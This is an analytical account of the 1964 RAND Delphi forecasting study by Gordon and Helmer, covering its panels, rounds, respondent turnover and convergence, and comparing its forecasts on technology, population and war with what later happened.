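# The 1964 RAND Long-Range Forecasting Study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer

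## Who was asked, and how the four rounds worked

In 1963 and 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer sent four rounds of questionnaires to six panels of experts, asking what the next ten to fifty years would bring. The panels dealt with scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space progress, war prevention and weapon systems. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked mostly on military questions, issued the results in September 1964 as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (paper P-2982). The study was the first large trial of the Delphi technique, in which experimenters question experts separately, in several rounds, and send everyone a summary of the group's answers before each new round.

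Helmer was a logician on RAND's staff. Born in Berlin in 1910, he earned his doctorate there under the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, moved to the United States in 1937, worked for Rudolf Carnap, another philosopher of science, and joined RAND in 1946. Gordon was a rocket engineer and only a consultant to RAND. According to *Theodore J. Gordon*, a profile by The Millennium Project, the futures-research group he later co-founded, he worked at the Douglas aircraft company from 1952 to 1968, where he was chief engineer of a Saturn rocket stage and took charge of early missile and spacecraft launches from Cape Canaveral. Forecasting later became his career, and Glenn (2024), in *A great gentle Giant has left us*, recalls that at 93 Gordon was still analysing a Delphi survey on artificial general intelligence.

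Gordon and Helmer argued that governments that rebuild cities, order weapons or found universities already act on some picture of the world decades ahead, whether or not anyone writes it down. Forecasts are reliable enough for next year's budget, and extrapolating from trends still works fairly well at five to ten years. Beyond that, planners have no theory to rely on, so they use intuition. Since they will do so anyway, Gordon and Helmer thought somebody should gather intuition systematically from people who know the subject. So much depends on the plans that even a slight gain in reliability would be worthwhile.

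The claim that orderly questioning improves on casual guessing is open to doubt. Nobody in 1964 could check a forecast for 1990, and Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their panels' dates were reliable. They asked readers to compare the method with its alternative, which was the same guesswork without a record. They also conceded that a study like theirs could not find the unexpected and could only narrow down the dates of developments already foreseeable by extrapolating from the present.

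### Questionnaires in place of a meeting

RAND had tried other ways of pooling expert judgment. In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) recalls an in-house project on how best to combine the tips of horse-racing handicappers, who publish forecasts daily and find out within 24 hours whether they were right. Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND then developed the Delphi technique and jokingly named it after the Greek oracle.

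Gordon and Helmer wanted to avoid face-to-face meetings, where the loudest person may prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and where people hate to abandon a view they have stated in front of colleagues. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, added evidence from psychology that the member who talks most tends to sway the group's opinion, and that success in swaying it has no significant correlation with competence in the problem. Groups also waste time on irrelevant material and press their members to compromise.

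Dalkey listed three features of the technique that address these faults. Respondents answer separately and anonymously, in writing, so nobody can dominate. The experimenters control what feedback the group gets, which cuts out much of the noise. And the group's view is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer in ranked order), so no one has to sign a joint statement, and some spread of opinion normally remains after the last round. In a 1967 paper, excerpted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Helmer argued that an exercise that ends in two camps has not failed, because it has made clear how each camp reasons.

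Gordon and Helmer called it a moot question whether this method worked better than a good discussion. They claimed that Delphi saved travel and gave some protection from the influence of oratory and prominent names, but admitted that respondents who saw where the majority stood still felt a mild pressure to join it. Three years later, Dalkey reported a small test in which ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty almanac-type questions, half by questionnaire and half in structured discussion. The questionnaire answers were, if anything, slightly more accurate, though the difference was significant on only one measure. A test this small, using almanac-type questions, gives only weak support for forecasts of the year 2000.

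Dalkey and Helmer had published a Delphi exercise on strategic bombing in the journal *Management Science* in 1963, so the 1964 report was not strictly the first published Delphi study, although Gordon later described it that way. The new study was far broader and applied the technique to the general future of society.

### The 82 respondents

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Of the 82, 35 were RAND staff and 7 were RAND consultants, so slightly more than half had a tie to RAND. The main text mentions 6 Europeans among the other 40, while the appendix lists 8 overseas participants. These figures could both be right if two participants came from other continents.

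By profession the group leaned heavily towards technology and mathematics:

| Profession | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 |
| Physical scientists | 17 |
| Mathematicians and logicians | 14 |
| Economists | 12 |
| Social scientists | 9 |
| Writers | 5 |
| Operations analysts | 4 |
| Military officers | 1 |

There is no heading for biologists or physicians. Some may be listed under another heading, but the gap is odd because the study's science panel went on to estimate dates for general immunization, artificial organs and the repair of hereditary defects.

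The last questionnaires included a box for respondents to tick if they did not mind being named in print. The appendix lists 31 names, all from outside RAND's staff. Among them are the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Stephen Toulmin, the mathematician Richard Hamming, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the rocket scientist William Pickering. The list does not show who sat on which panel, and it omits the 35 RAND staff members, who were the largest single group.

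Gordon and Helmer say almost nothing about how they chose these people. They do not explain where the list of 150 came from, what made someone an expert, who assigned people to panels, or why some 70 people never answered. The few hints are that Clarke and Ferdinand Lundberg had both just written books about the future, which appear in the report's bibliography, and that one of the authors had met Gabor and de Jouvenel in person. Gordon describes a fuller procedure in a later handbook. He recommends a grid with the skills a study needs along one side and the candidates along the other, and warns that asking experts to nominate other experts tends to turn up cliques. The 1964 study ran that risk because 42 of its 82 respondents were staff or consultants of one institute. Colleagues there could also discuss the questions between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer mention no rule against it.

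### How many stayed for all four rounds

Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart. Gordon and Helmer mailed every respondent the questionnaires for all six panels so that everyone could follow the whole experiment, with those for their own panel on coloured paper. Quite a few people also filled in other panels' questionnaires, and the experimenters from then on treated them as members of those panels too.

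The panels returned 348 questionnaires, an average of 14.5 per panel and round, but the people who answered changed a great deal from round to round. The appendix gives the number of replies in each round and the percentage of each panel that answered four, three, two or one of the rounds, but not the size of the panels. Panels of 36, 23, 26, 29, 32 and 25 members reproduce both sets of figures. The percentage of the science panel that answered every round is garbled in the public scan; 8 percent, or three people, fits both sets. The first column below and the last two are therefore calculations from the appendix.

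| Panel | Members | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Answered all four | Answered only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 36 | 15 | 11 | 18 | 23 | 3 | 17 |
| Population | 23 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Automation | 26 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| Space | 29 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 6 | 13 |
| War prevention | 32 | 18 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 6 | 17 |
| Weapons | 25 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
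| Total | 171 | 90 | 63 | 86 | 109 | 33 | 79 |

The 82 participants held 171 panel memberships, a little over two each. Only 33 of those memberships, fewer than one in five, lasted through all four rounds, and 79 consisted of a single questionnaire. The Delphi technique depends on people seeing the group's answers and then reconsidering their own, but those who answered only once gave no revised answer. The weapons panel came closest to this design, with ten of its 25 members taking part in every round. The science panel was furthest from it, even though Gordon and Helmer used that panel to show how the procedure worked.

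### Three forecasts, round by round

In the first questionnaire, members of the science panel listed inventions and breakthroughs that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The experimenters reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, each member divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods for each item, according to how likely they thought it was to arrive in each period.

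Gordon and Helmer used these answers to estimate a 50%-year for each respondent and item, the year by which that person gave the event an even chance of having happened. They then took the median of the panel's 50%-years and measured disagreement by the quartile range, the span containing the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the panel expected even odds before 1972 and a quarter only after 1988.

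That item and two others went as follows, with the quartiles in brackets.

| Item | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | settled | settled |
| Chemical control of heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The experimenters decided that weather forecasts and nine other items had reached a reasonable consensus, so they stopped asking for dates on them. The third questionnaire gave the result for weather forecasts as "not within 5 but within 35 years" and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to object. This range spanned thirty years, which made it easy to agree with. Only eleven panel members had returned the second questionnaire, so at most eleven people had supplied the dates behind the range.

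This left 39 items without a consensus. Gordon and Helmer picked 17 that they thought deserved further questions, and acknowledged using their own discretion. They dropped the other 22, which the panel had considered only once. For instance, a theory that would permit earthquake prediction and the relay of solar energy by satellite were both on the second questionnaire but not the third. Gordon and Helmer do not state how narrow the spread of answers had to be to count as a consensus, or give criteria for deciding which disputed items were worth pursuing. Any later figure for how far opinions converged therefore excludes the disputed questions they dropped.

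The experimenters reworded the questions on heredity and personality drugs before sending them back to the panel. They suspected that vague phrasing had caused some of the disagreement, and several respondents had told them as much. "Chemical control over heredity" became the feasibility of controlling hereditary defects through molecular engineering. The fourth round narrowed this to some hereditary defects and noted that the question was about feasibility, not acceptance. "Popular use of personality control drugs" became the widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to produce specific psychological reactions. In the fourth round, the experimenters also excluded alcohol and asked about changes in personality characteristics instead of reactions.

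In the third round, members gave their 50%-year directly, along with a 90%-year, and those with unusually early or late dates had to explain them. The fourth questionnaire set out a majority view and a minority argument for each item. The majority view was "by 2000" for both heredity and the drugs. The minority on heredity thought the change would take longer or never come, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, and to reach it they would first have to learn to grow it outside the womb. The minority on the drugs expected them to take fifty years or more, because research had barely begun and hostile public opinion would slow it down.

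After that, the quartile range for heredity shrank from 51 years in the second round to 20, and the range for the drugs shrank from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer declared a reasonably narrow consensus on both. The median for the drugs moved 17 years earlier, even though the only argument the panel had just read was for a later date, so the minority's reasons probably did not cause those answers to converge.

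One possible explanation is the new wording, and another is the new people. Eleven members answered the second round and 23 answered the fourth, so at least twelve of those behind the final median had not answered the original question. When Gordon and Helmer discussed the third-round figures, they mentioned the changing panel. They suggested only as a conjecture that sharper wording had narrowed the ranges, and they were even less sure what had shifted the medians. A third possible explanation is that a group's estimates converge to some extent just because people are asked again. In an experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, 23 people answered twenty almanac-type questions with feedback between rounds, while a control group of 11 was simply told to think again. On all but two of the questions, the control group's answers converged about as much and were about as accurate.

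### What the authors would have changed

Gordon and Helmer devoted several pages to the defects of their own procedure and tried to separate the ones they could have avoided from those inherent in the method. Harold Sackman, a later critic at RAND, went much further in his criticism of the technique.

They began with the turnover. Some change in a panel did no harm, they thought, but too many substitutions got in the way of convergence, and they suggested putting participants under some form of contract. The two-month gaps between rounds had made matters worse. People dropped out while they waited, and others may have changed their minds because the world had changed in the meantime. With better preparation, and perhaps without overseas respondents, a round might take one month. (That economy would have cost them Gabor and de Jouvenel, whom they thanked as particularly helpful.)

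Ambiguity was a larger fault. Gordon and Helmer estimated that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and in several cases they had asked for the date of something that could only happen gradually. One respondent complained that two people who agreed on every point of technology and politics might still give answers at opposite ends of the range, only because they had read the question differently. Gordon and Helmer promised more specific wording, within limits, because they feared that questions drafted like legal contracts would drive respondents away.

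Each panel's subject was so wide that nobody could be expert in all of it, and volunteers from other panels diluted the expertise further. One respondent preferred a single expert's opinion to that of several experts mixed with "a multitude of incompetent guessers". Gordon and Helmer considered narrower panels, or letting people leave blanks, but were most drawn to having respondents answer every question and rate their own competence on each. By 1967 Dalkey had results showing no significant correlation between individuals' self-ratings and their accuracy. Researchers could usually use the ratings, though, to pick out a more confident subgroup that did slightly but consistently better than the whole group.

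Gordon and Helmer also wished they had added a panel on international relations, and they responded at some length to a worry about self-fulfilling forecasts. They most readily accepted the objection that reporting the median pushes aside people with extreme views, who may turn out to be right. In principle the technique protects such people, because they can give their reasons and the panel has to weigh them. But Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons or given the panel a proper chance to criticise them, and had let go of items that deserved a longer look. They would have done better to insist, even if that meant a fifth round.

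A fifth round might not have helped. In Dalkey's test with the ten students, the questionnaire groups were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. He could not tell whether the students were tired from doing each set of questions in a single afternoon, or whether everything useful had come out by the second round and the later estimates just drifted.

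## Four panels that dated developments: science, automation, space and weapons

The panels on science, automation, space and weapons worked in much the same way. Their members proposed things that people might invent or build and estimated when each would arrive. They produced 136 items: 31 in science, 25 in automation, 48 in space and 32 in weapons. Respondents could also answer "never", so some quartile ranges run from a year to "never". In those cases, at least a quarter of the panel thought the development would never happen.

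Gordon and Helmer drew the results as bar charts, in order of median date, and printed exact years for only some of the items. Most of those years appear in the weapons chapter, in a list of 19 developments from the other panels with Gordon and Helmer's own ideas for military uses. For cheap oral contraceptives, for example, they suggested secretly adding them to an enemy's water supply. Most of the forecasts below come from that list.

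| Panel | Development | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Global system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 |
| Automation | Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Automation | Widespread automatic decision-making by managers | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| Science | Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 |
| Science | Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 |
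| Automation | Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Space | Rocket fuel and raw materials made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 |
| Science | General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 |
| Space | Commercial rocket transport around the globe | 2000 | 1985–never |
| Automation | Direct link between brain and computer | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| Science | Direct link between brain and computer | 2020 | 1990–never |
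| Science | Education by recording information on the brain | 2600 | 1997–never |
| Space | Military force on the Moon | never | 1999–never |

### Science

The science panel looked furthest ahead, with its typical item 25 years in the future, compared with 20 years for the automation and space panels and 10 for the weapons panel. The science list starts with affordable desalination of sea water and ends with telepathy.

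Controlled fusion, which would produce power by joining light atomic nuclei, had a median forecast date of 1986, and three quarters of the panel gave it at least even odds of arriving by 2000. No power station ran on fusion in either year. General immunization did not arrive on time either. In 2000 vaccines still worked only against particular diseases, and many diseases had no vaccine.

The predictions of oral contraception and automatic translation deserve less credit than Bauman (2020) gives them in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, which counts both as having come true. The contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960. Automatic translation exists now, but it came later than the panels forecast. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984, which they put together from the panels' median dates, included translating machines. The programs of that year produced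 rough drafts at best, except in a few narrow subjects such as weather bulletins.

The experimenters conceded that the latest dates on the list did not mean much. The median date for teaching people by recording information directly on the brain was 2600, though nobody had a theory that pointed to that year. At least a quarter of the panel expected the technique by 1997, and at least another quarter said never. The only later items were a coma long enough to serve as a form of time travel and the use of telepathy in communications. Control of gravity had a median before 2100, and Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel had not rejected it outright.

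### A machine with an IQ above 150

In the second round, the experimenters asked the automation panel to date "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The upper quartile of the answers was "never". The science panel had the same item on its list, and the experimenters announced a consensus there that it would not happen for decades, if ever. The item is not among that panel's final 31.

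The automation panel's third questionnaire replaced the item with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. One minority argument was that this would happen within 20 years because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. For the fourth round, the experimenters specified that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

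Gordon and Helmer offered this sequence as an example of what they had hoped to achieve by removing ambiguity. The range narrowed, but the panel had not reached agreement on the original question, because the experimenters had replaced it with a different one. The first wording compares machines with every other intelligence on the planet, and the answer depends on what the machines do and how much that matters. The second requires only a score above 150 on an IQ test. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 2,300 scores that high. People who do tend to be good at other mental work too, which makes the score informative about them, but a machine might reach it and be good at little else.

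No machine passed this test by 2000. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can read and answer questions printed in English, with diagrams, so the ability that the fourth questionnaire described now exists, about 35 years after the median. It is harder to establish whether a particular system deserves a score above 150, because developers may have trained it on published tests and their answers, and test makers have few people in that range to calibrate against. Even an undisputed score of 150 would not show whether computers had become the most significant intelligence on earth.

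### Other automation forecasts

The science and automation panels both dated a link between brain and computer that would allow people to extend their intelligence. The science panel's median was 2020, with a quartile range from 1990 to never. The automation panel's median was 2010, with a quartile range from 1985 to 2600. Although the medians are only ten years apart, estimates within each panel varied widely. The panels were also not independent, since the average respondent belonged to two.

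The item's use of the word "symbiosis" for this link may have been part of the trouble. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) gave a direct link a good chance of existing by 2000, earlier than either panel's median, but he also described researchers working with a computer through a display screen as the beginning of a true symbiosis. Symbiosis in that loose sense arrived long ago, but a direct link that extended a person's intelligence had not arrived by 2020. Experimental implants at that time let a few paralysed patients move a cursor or a robotic arm, which only restored a lost ability.

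The automation panel dated each item separately, even when one affected another. It expected both automatic translators and a universal language that would grow out of automated communication. Before the last round, the experimenters passed on the view that such a language might become possible but would never develop, because automatic translation would make it less necessary. Their picture of the year 2000 still included a universal language. By 1967 Helmer thought forecasters should examine how each development changes the odds of the others instead of treating them in isolation.

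Some of the more modest forecasts were more accurate. Judging by the item's place in the chart, the panel expected shops to have direct links to banks, for checking credit and recording purchases, between 1974 and 1979. Card networks began to check credit electronically in the 1970s, though most shops joined later. The panel also expected newspapers to be sent to homes by facsimile and printed there at some time between 1990 and 2010. Newspapers reached homes electronically in those years, but people read them on screens.

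### Unemployment

The automation panel also expected computers to displace a quarter of the work force from offices and services between 1974 and 1979. American unemployment stayed far below that level in those years, but this does not quite refute the forecast, because displaced workers may have found other jobs.

Almost all the panel's members thought that unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval. Most of the others believed that governments could prevent severe disruption, or at least treat it once it had begun. One respondent disagreed, writing that employment had no relation to the level of technology and that technical change was no faster than it had been for a century. Members proposed ten countermeasures, and the panel rated how well each would work, how desirable it was and how likely governments were to adopt it.

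| Countermeasure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create new types of employment | moderate to high | high | moderate to high |
| Retrain people who lose jobs to automation | moderate | moderate to high | high |
| All-out vocational training | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Education for better use of leisure | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high |
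| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Two compulsory years of education after high school | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Cut the working week by 20% | minor to moderate | neutral to moderate | moderate to high |
| Massive public works | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate |
| Lower the retirement age by five years | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate |
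| Protect household and service jobs from automation | nil to minor | negative | minor |

Gordon and Helmer noticed that the three ratings were highly correlated. Governments may tend to adopt what works, or the panelists may have judged the measures they liked to be both effective and likely. Only the creation of new types of employment was rated more than moderately effective, and it is closer to a desired result than to a policy.

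In a survey about AI, Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts still strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the general public supported those as well as a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The closest item to a job guarantee on the 1964 list was public works modelled on those of the 1930s, and the panel was neutral about whether that was desirable.

### Space

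The quartile ranges were very narrow for space events expected within about 15 years. Half the panel's answers for the satellite system, for example, fell within a three-year span. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that their space specialists expected to keep. On this explanation, the panel agreed largely because its members knew the same plans.

Space programs followed the plans for a while. The chart places a manned landing on the Moon between the satellite system (1968) and manned inspection of satellites (1970), and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. But the panel expected the Soviet Union to achieve both the first rendezvous in orbit and the first manned flight past the Moon. American crews did both first, and no Soviet crew ever flew to the Moon.

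The median forecasts implied a permanent lunar base with ten men by 1984 and a landing on Mars by 2000. In 1967, Helmer still called a Mars landing by 2000 almost certain. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and neither the base nor the Mars landing happened by the forecast dates.

The panel agreed less about developments beyond the timetable. It agreed that someone would eventually make rocket fuel on the Moon, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 1980 to 2020. Some members thought it would take at least 50 years, if it ever happened, because of the cost of shipping the machinery. Members also disagreed about rocket transport on Earth. A few expected it before 2000, at least for mail, military purposes and remote places such as the polar regions. Many of the 48 median dates fell in the first decade, about as many fell more than 50 years away, and fewer fell in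 between.

### Weapons

Secrecy hampered the weapons panel. Members who knew about classified projects had to be careful about what they wrote, and those without access did not know what the military was already building. Gordon and Helmer thought a classified version of the study would have produced more items and more reliable dates.

The weapons panel proposed 58 weapon systems. The experimenters dropped 26 of them because most members thought they were barely feasible, too ineffective to matter, or both. The list of the remaining 32 begins with small nuclear weapons for ground troops and ends with mind reading. It also includes lasers for range-finding, biological agents that destroy the will to resist, and dolphins trained to look for submarines.

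For most of these weapons, the panel gave three dates. One assumed that existing policy would continue, another assumed a crash programme, and the third was when members expected the weapon to be ready, given how likely they thought a crash programme was. For more than half the weapons, they thought a crash programme could cut the wait by at least half.

The third date should have fallen between the other two, but in a few cases it was later than both. Gordon and Helmer suspected that members had at first silently assumed that somebody would decide to build the weapon, and had dropped this assumption when asked what they really expected. If so, the "existing policy" dates were too early as forecasts, because continuing existing policy might mean that nobody built the weapon.

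The dates actually expected were also less precise. Gordon and Helmer measured precision as the inverse of the quartile range. It typically fell by 30 percent, which means the range was about 43 percent wider. They attributed this to the difficulty of guessing whether a government would order a crash programme.

### What the convergence measures

On questions that these four panels answered more than once, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths of the first, so a spread of 40 years would shrink to 25. The median ratio of final to first range was .60 for science, .73 for automation, .63 for space and .61 for weapons.

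The answers moved closer together, but this does not show that they became more accurate. New wording, new panel members and pressure to agree with the majority can all narrow a range even when the majority is wrong, and the ratios do not separate these influences from the effect of good arguments. Rewording worked for the IQ item but did not reliably help, and Gordon and Helmer could find no general pattern.

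Later experiments at RAND used forecasts that researchers could check within months. In *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown asked 31 people in July 1970 to estimate, with probabilities, what various quantities would be that December. The true answers tended to fall in the tails of their distributions, which showed that people had been overconfident. Pooling the answers helped, and only four of the 31 people outscored the group.

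Agreement can still give some clue to accuracy. Dalkey and Brown (1971) ran a two-round Delphi exercise with eight groups of about 20 people, reported in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. Bernice Brown had also analysed the responses to the 1964 study. The spread of a group's answers was more closely related to its accuracy on short-range predictions than on almanac questions. The same relation may not hold for forecasts decades ahead, or after experimenters have spent several rounds encouraging people to agree.

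### How the ranges grew with distance

Gordon and Helmer found that their panels disagreed more about the dates of more distant events. Among items with medians up to 2020, the interquartile range was on average about as long as the time from 1964 to the median, and the median lay about a third of the way through it. If the median is *x* years away, the lower quartile is therefore about 2*x*/3 years away and the upper quartile about 5*x*/3. For an event with a median of 2000, which was 36 years away, the quartiles would be about 1988 and 2024.

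For fusion, whose median date was 22 years away, the rule gives quartiles of 1979 and 2001, very close to the actual 1980 and 2000. It fits very poorly for the automation panel's forecast of a link between brain and computer, giving 1995 to 2041 when the panel's range was 1985 to 2600.

The range covers the middle half of the respondents' 50%-years, so even where the rule works, it does not mean that the event has a 50 percent chance of falling inside it. Each respondent was also uncertain. The science, automation and space panels gave some indication of this uncertainty by naming the year by which they were 90 percent confident the event would happen. For events with medians up to 2000, that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50%-year. If the ratio held for fusion, the panel was 90 percent confident of having it by about 2004.

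## Two panels with other tasks: population and the prevention of war

The population panel estimated the world's birth and death rates up to 2050, and the experimenters used these rates to calculate the world's population. The war panel estimated the chance of another major war and rated measures that might prevent one.

### From birth and death rates to a population

The population panel started from current annual rates of 36 births and 19 deaths per thousand people, or growth of 1.7 percent a year. Brown (1968) reports in *Delphi Process* that members expected the birth rate to fall to between 15 and 26 by 2050, and the death rate to between 10 and 17. Births would therefore fall by at least 10 per thousand and deaths by at most 9, so growth would slow.

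Gordon and Helmer roughly calculated the population that each respondent's rates implied for every year, then took the median and quartiles of those figures. This kept each person's assumptions together, since someone who expected many births might also have expected many deaths. As a check, they calculated the population directly from the panel's median and quartile growth rates and got much the same curves.

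In the last round, the experimenters reminded the panel that small differences in the rates matter a great deal over such a long period. A population of 3.1 billion, roughly that of 1963, would reach 7.4 billion in 2050 if it grew by 10 per thousand every year, and 11.3 billion if it grew by 15 per thousand.

The forecasts were too low, at least for the two years that have passed:

| Year | 1964 forecast | United Nations figure |
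|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion | about 4.8 billion |
| 2000 | 5.1 billion | about 6.2 billion |
| 2100 | about 8 billion | about 10.2 billion (projected) |

The panel's questions stopped at 2050, so the figure for 2100 is probably Gordon and Helmer's own extension of the curve, which they offered only as conceivable. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* (2026), the world passed five billion on 11 July 1987, about twelve years before the panel expected it to reach that figure. It reached eight billion in 2022.

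Part of the error came from the death rate, which was already below 10 per thousand by 1990, lower than the panel's range for 2050. The birth rate fell, as the panel expected, and is now near the bottom of the panel's forecast range.

The panel expected people to have fewer children, and even the upper quartile of its population forecasts was below a simple extrapolation of past growth. Gordon and Helmer were surprised at how confident members were that the population curve would begin to level off within a generation.

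Extrapolating growth at a constant 1.7 percent a year gives a population of about 5.8 billion for 2000, which is still too low but closer than the panel's 5.1 billion. For 2100, the same calculation gives 31 billion. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. The panel was right that growth would slow, but it expected this to happen too soon.

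### Birth control, medicine and food

The panel's reasons mostly concerned how widely people would accept birth control, how fast medicine would advance, and how well the world would produce and distribute food. Members disagreed most about the first. They agreed much more about when contraceptives would be available than about whether people would use them.

Nearly all members assumed that medicine would progress, but most thought food supplies would not improve enough for the death rate to fall as far as medicine allowed. A minority predicted famine. In the third round, the experimenters told the panel that the world consumed about 7.5 trillion calories a day, or about 2,400 per person, and asked members to compare future needs with what farmers could produce.

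Gordon and Helmer checked these views against the other panels' forecasts. The science panel expected commercial production of synthetic protein within 40 years and large-scale ocean farming early in the next century. But the automation panel's median date for international agreements guaranteeing everyone a minimum standard of living was 2024, so the world might produce enough food long before everyone could get it.

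The panel's median population curve levelled off without a famine, and Gordon and Helmer wondered whether members would have remained so optimistic after another round or two. There is little reason to think the forecast would have changed, since the curves from the first and last sets of answers hardly differed, although turnover in the panel makes that comparison weak. The actual population grew faster than the panel forecast, and famine did not stop its growth.

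### The chance of another major war

The population forecasts assumed no nuclear war. The war panel estimated the probability of another major war within 10 years and within 25 years, first in June 1963 and again in January 1964.

The 10-year median was 10 percent in both rounds. For 25 years, Gordon and Helmer give a median of 25 percent in their summary and 20 percent in a later discussion, without dating either figure. They also report that the estimates dropped between the two rounds, so 25 percent is probably the June median and 20 percent the January one.

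The 10-year median did not change, but the middle half of the answers also moved clearly downwards. Since the panel's membership had changed, Gordon and Helmer looked separately at the people who had answered both times. None had raised their 10-year estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value, for example from 10 percent to 8 percent. Gordon and Helmer took this as some evidence that events in the intervening seven months had made people more hopeful. They did not name the events, but one candidate is the treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

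The two periods ended around 1974 and 1989 without a third world war. This does not show the estimates were too high, because an event with a 20 percent chance fails to happen four times out of five.

The experimenters also asked how a major war would start if there was one. On average, the panel gave a 45 percent chance to a political crisis that escalated and 37 percent to rising violence in a minor war already under way. It gave 11 percent to inadvertence and 7 percent to a surprise attack when there was no obvious crisis. These estimates barely changed between the two dates. In their commentary, Gordon and Helmer named inadvertence alongside escalation as the main danger, although the panel thought the two kinds of escalation together were more than seven times as likely as inadvertence.

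### Forty-two ways to prevent it

Panel members proposed 42 measures for making war less likely. They then judged how desirable each was, how effective it would be and how likely governments were to adopt it. Many answers were in words instead of numbers, so Gordon and Helmer had to interpret them, and they called their ranking by desirability approximate.

The measures at the top of the list were:

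1. a build-up of the Western bloc's conventional forces
2. better protection for command systems and for the forces that would retaliate after an attack
3. weapons on both sides that could survive an attack and respond later, but could not carry out a surprise attack
4. closer political and economic unity among the advanced democracies
5. an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to seek peace and keep other countries from developing nuclear weapons

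Unilateral steps towards disarmament by the United States ranked last. Just above them were recognition of Communist China and East Germany, buffer zones between the major powers, and encouragement for scientists to refuse to work on weapons. Governments could still adopt a low-ranked measure, as the United States did when it recognised East Germany in 1974 and the People's Republic of China in 1979.

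One respondent thought some of the proposals would make matters worse. For instance, a clear American statement of which interests nuclear weapons protected would imply permission to attack everything else. The proposal to strengthen the United Nations with the aim of forming a world government came eleventh, although the same respondent strongly opposed it. People have always escaped oppression by fleeing to another country, the respondent argued, and under a single government they would have nowhere to go.

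Gordon and Helmer were struck by the lack of new ideas, and by how much the panel expected from the old ones.

### Why the risk fell by 75 percent, or by 25

In the last round, the experimenters asked each member how likely a major war would be if governments vigorously pursued the measures he favoured. The group's median estimate fell by 75 percent for the 10-year period and by 70 percent for the 25-year period. If the January medians were 10 and 20 percent, they fell to 2.5 and 6 percent.

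Gordon and Helmer also calculated how far each person had reduced his own estimate. The median of these individual reductions was only 25 percent for 10 years and 33 percent for 25 years. Both sets of figures can be correct, as five invented answers show:

| Respondent (invented) | Risk under existing policy | Risk with favoured measures | Individual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 0% |
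| B | 2% | 1.5% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 2.5% | 75% |
| D | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| E | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 2.5% | 25% |

The group's median falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, a drop of 75 percent, only because C, who happens to be in the middle, greatly lowers his or her estimate. The individual reductions, in order, are 0, 20, 25, 50 and 75 percent, so the median reduction is 25 percent.

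The smaller figure better indicates how much a typical member expected from the measures. Gordon and Helmer still considered it strong evidence of optimism, but they seem to have relied on the larger figure in their picture of 1984. They put the chance of avoiding a third world war before then at 80 to 85 percent if present trends continued and 95 percent with appropriate policies. Cutting the risk by a quarter or a third would have raised the chance only to between 85 and 90 percent.

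Each member judged the policies he himself favoured, so neither figure measures the effect of any one programme. Two members could both expect a large reduction from contradictory policies.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Gordon and Helmer called even a 20 percent chance of war within 25 years intolerable and urged a major effort to reduce it. If governments had acted on the forecast, they would have helped to make it wrong. One panelist objected that some of the study's predictions might have this kind of effect.

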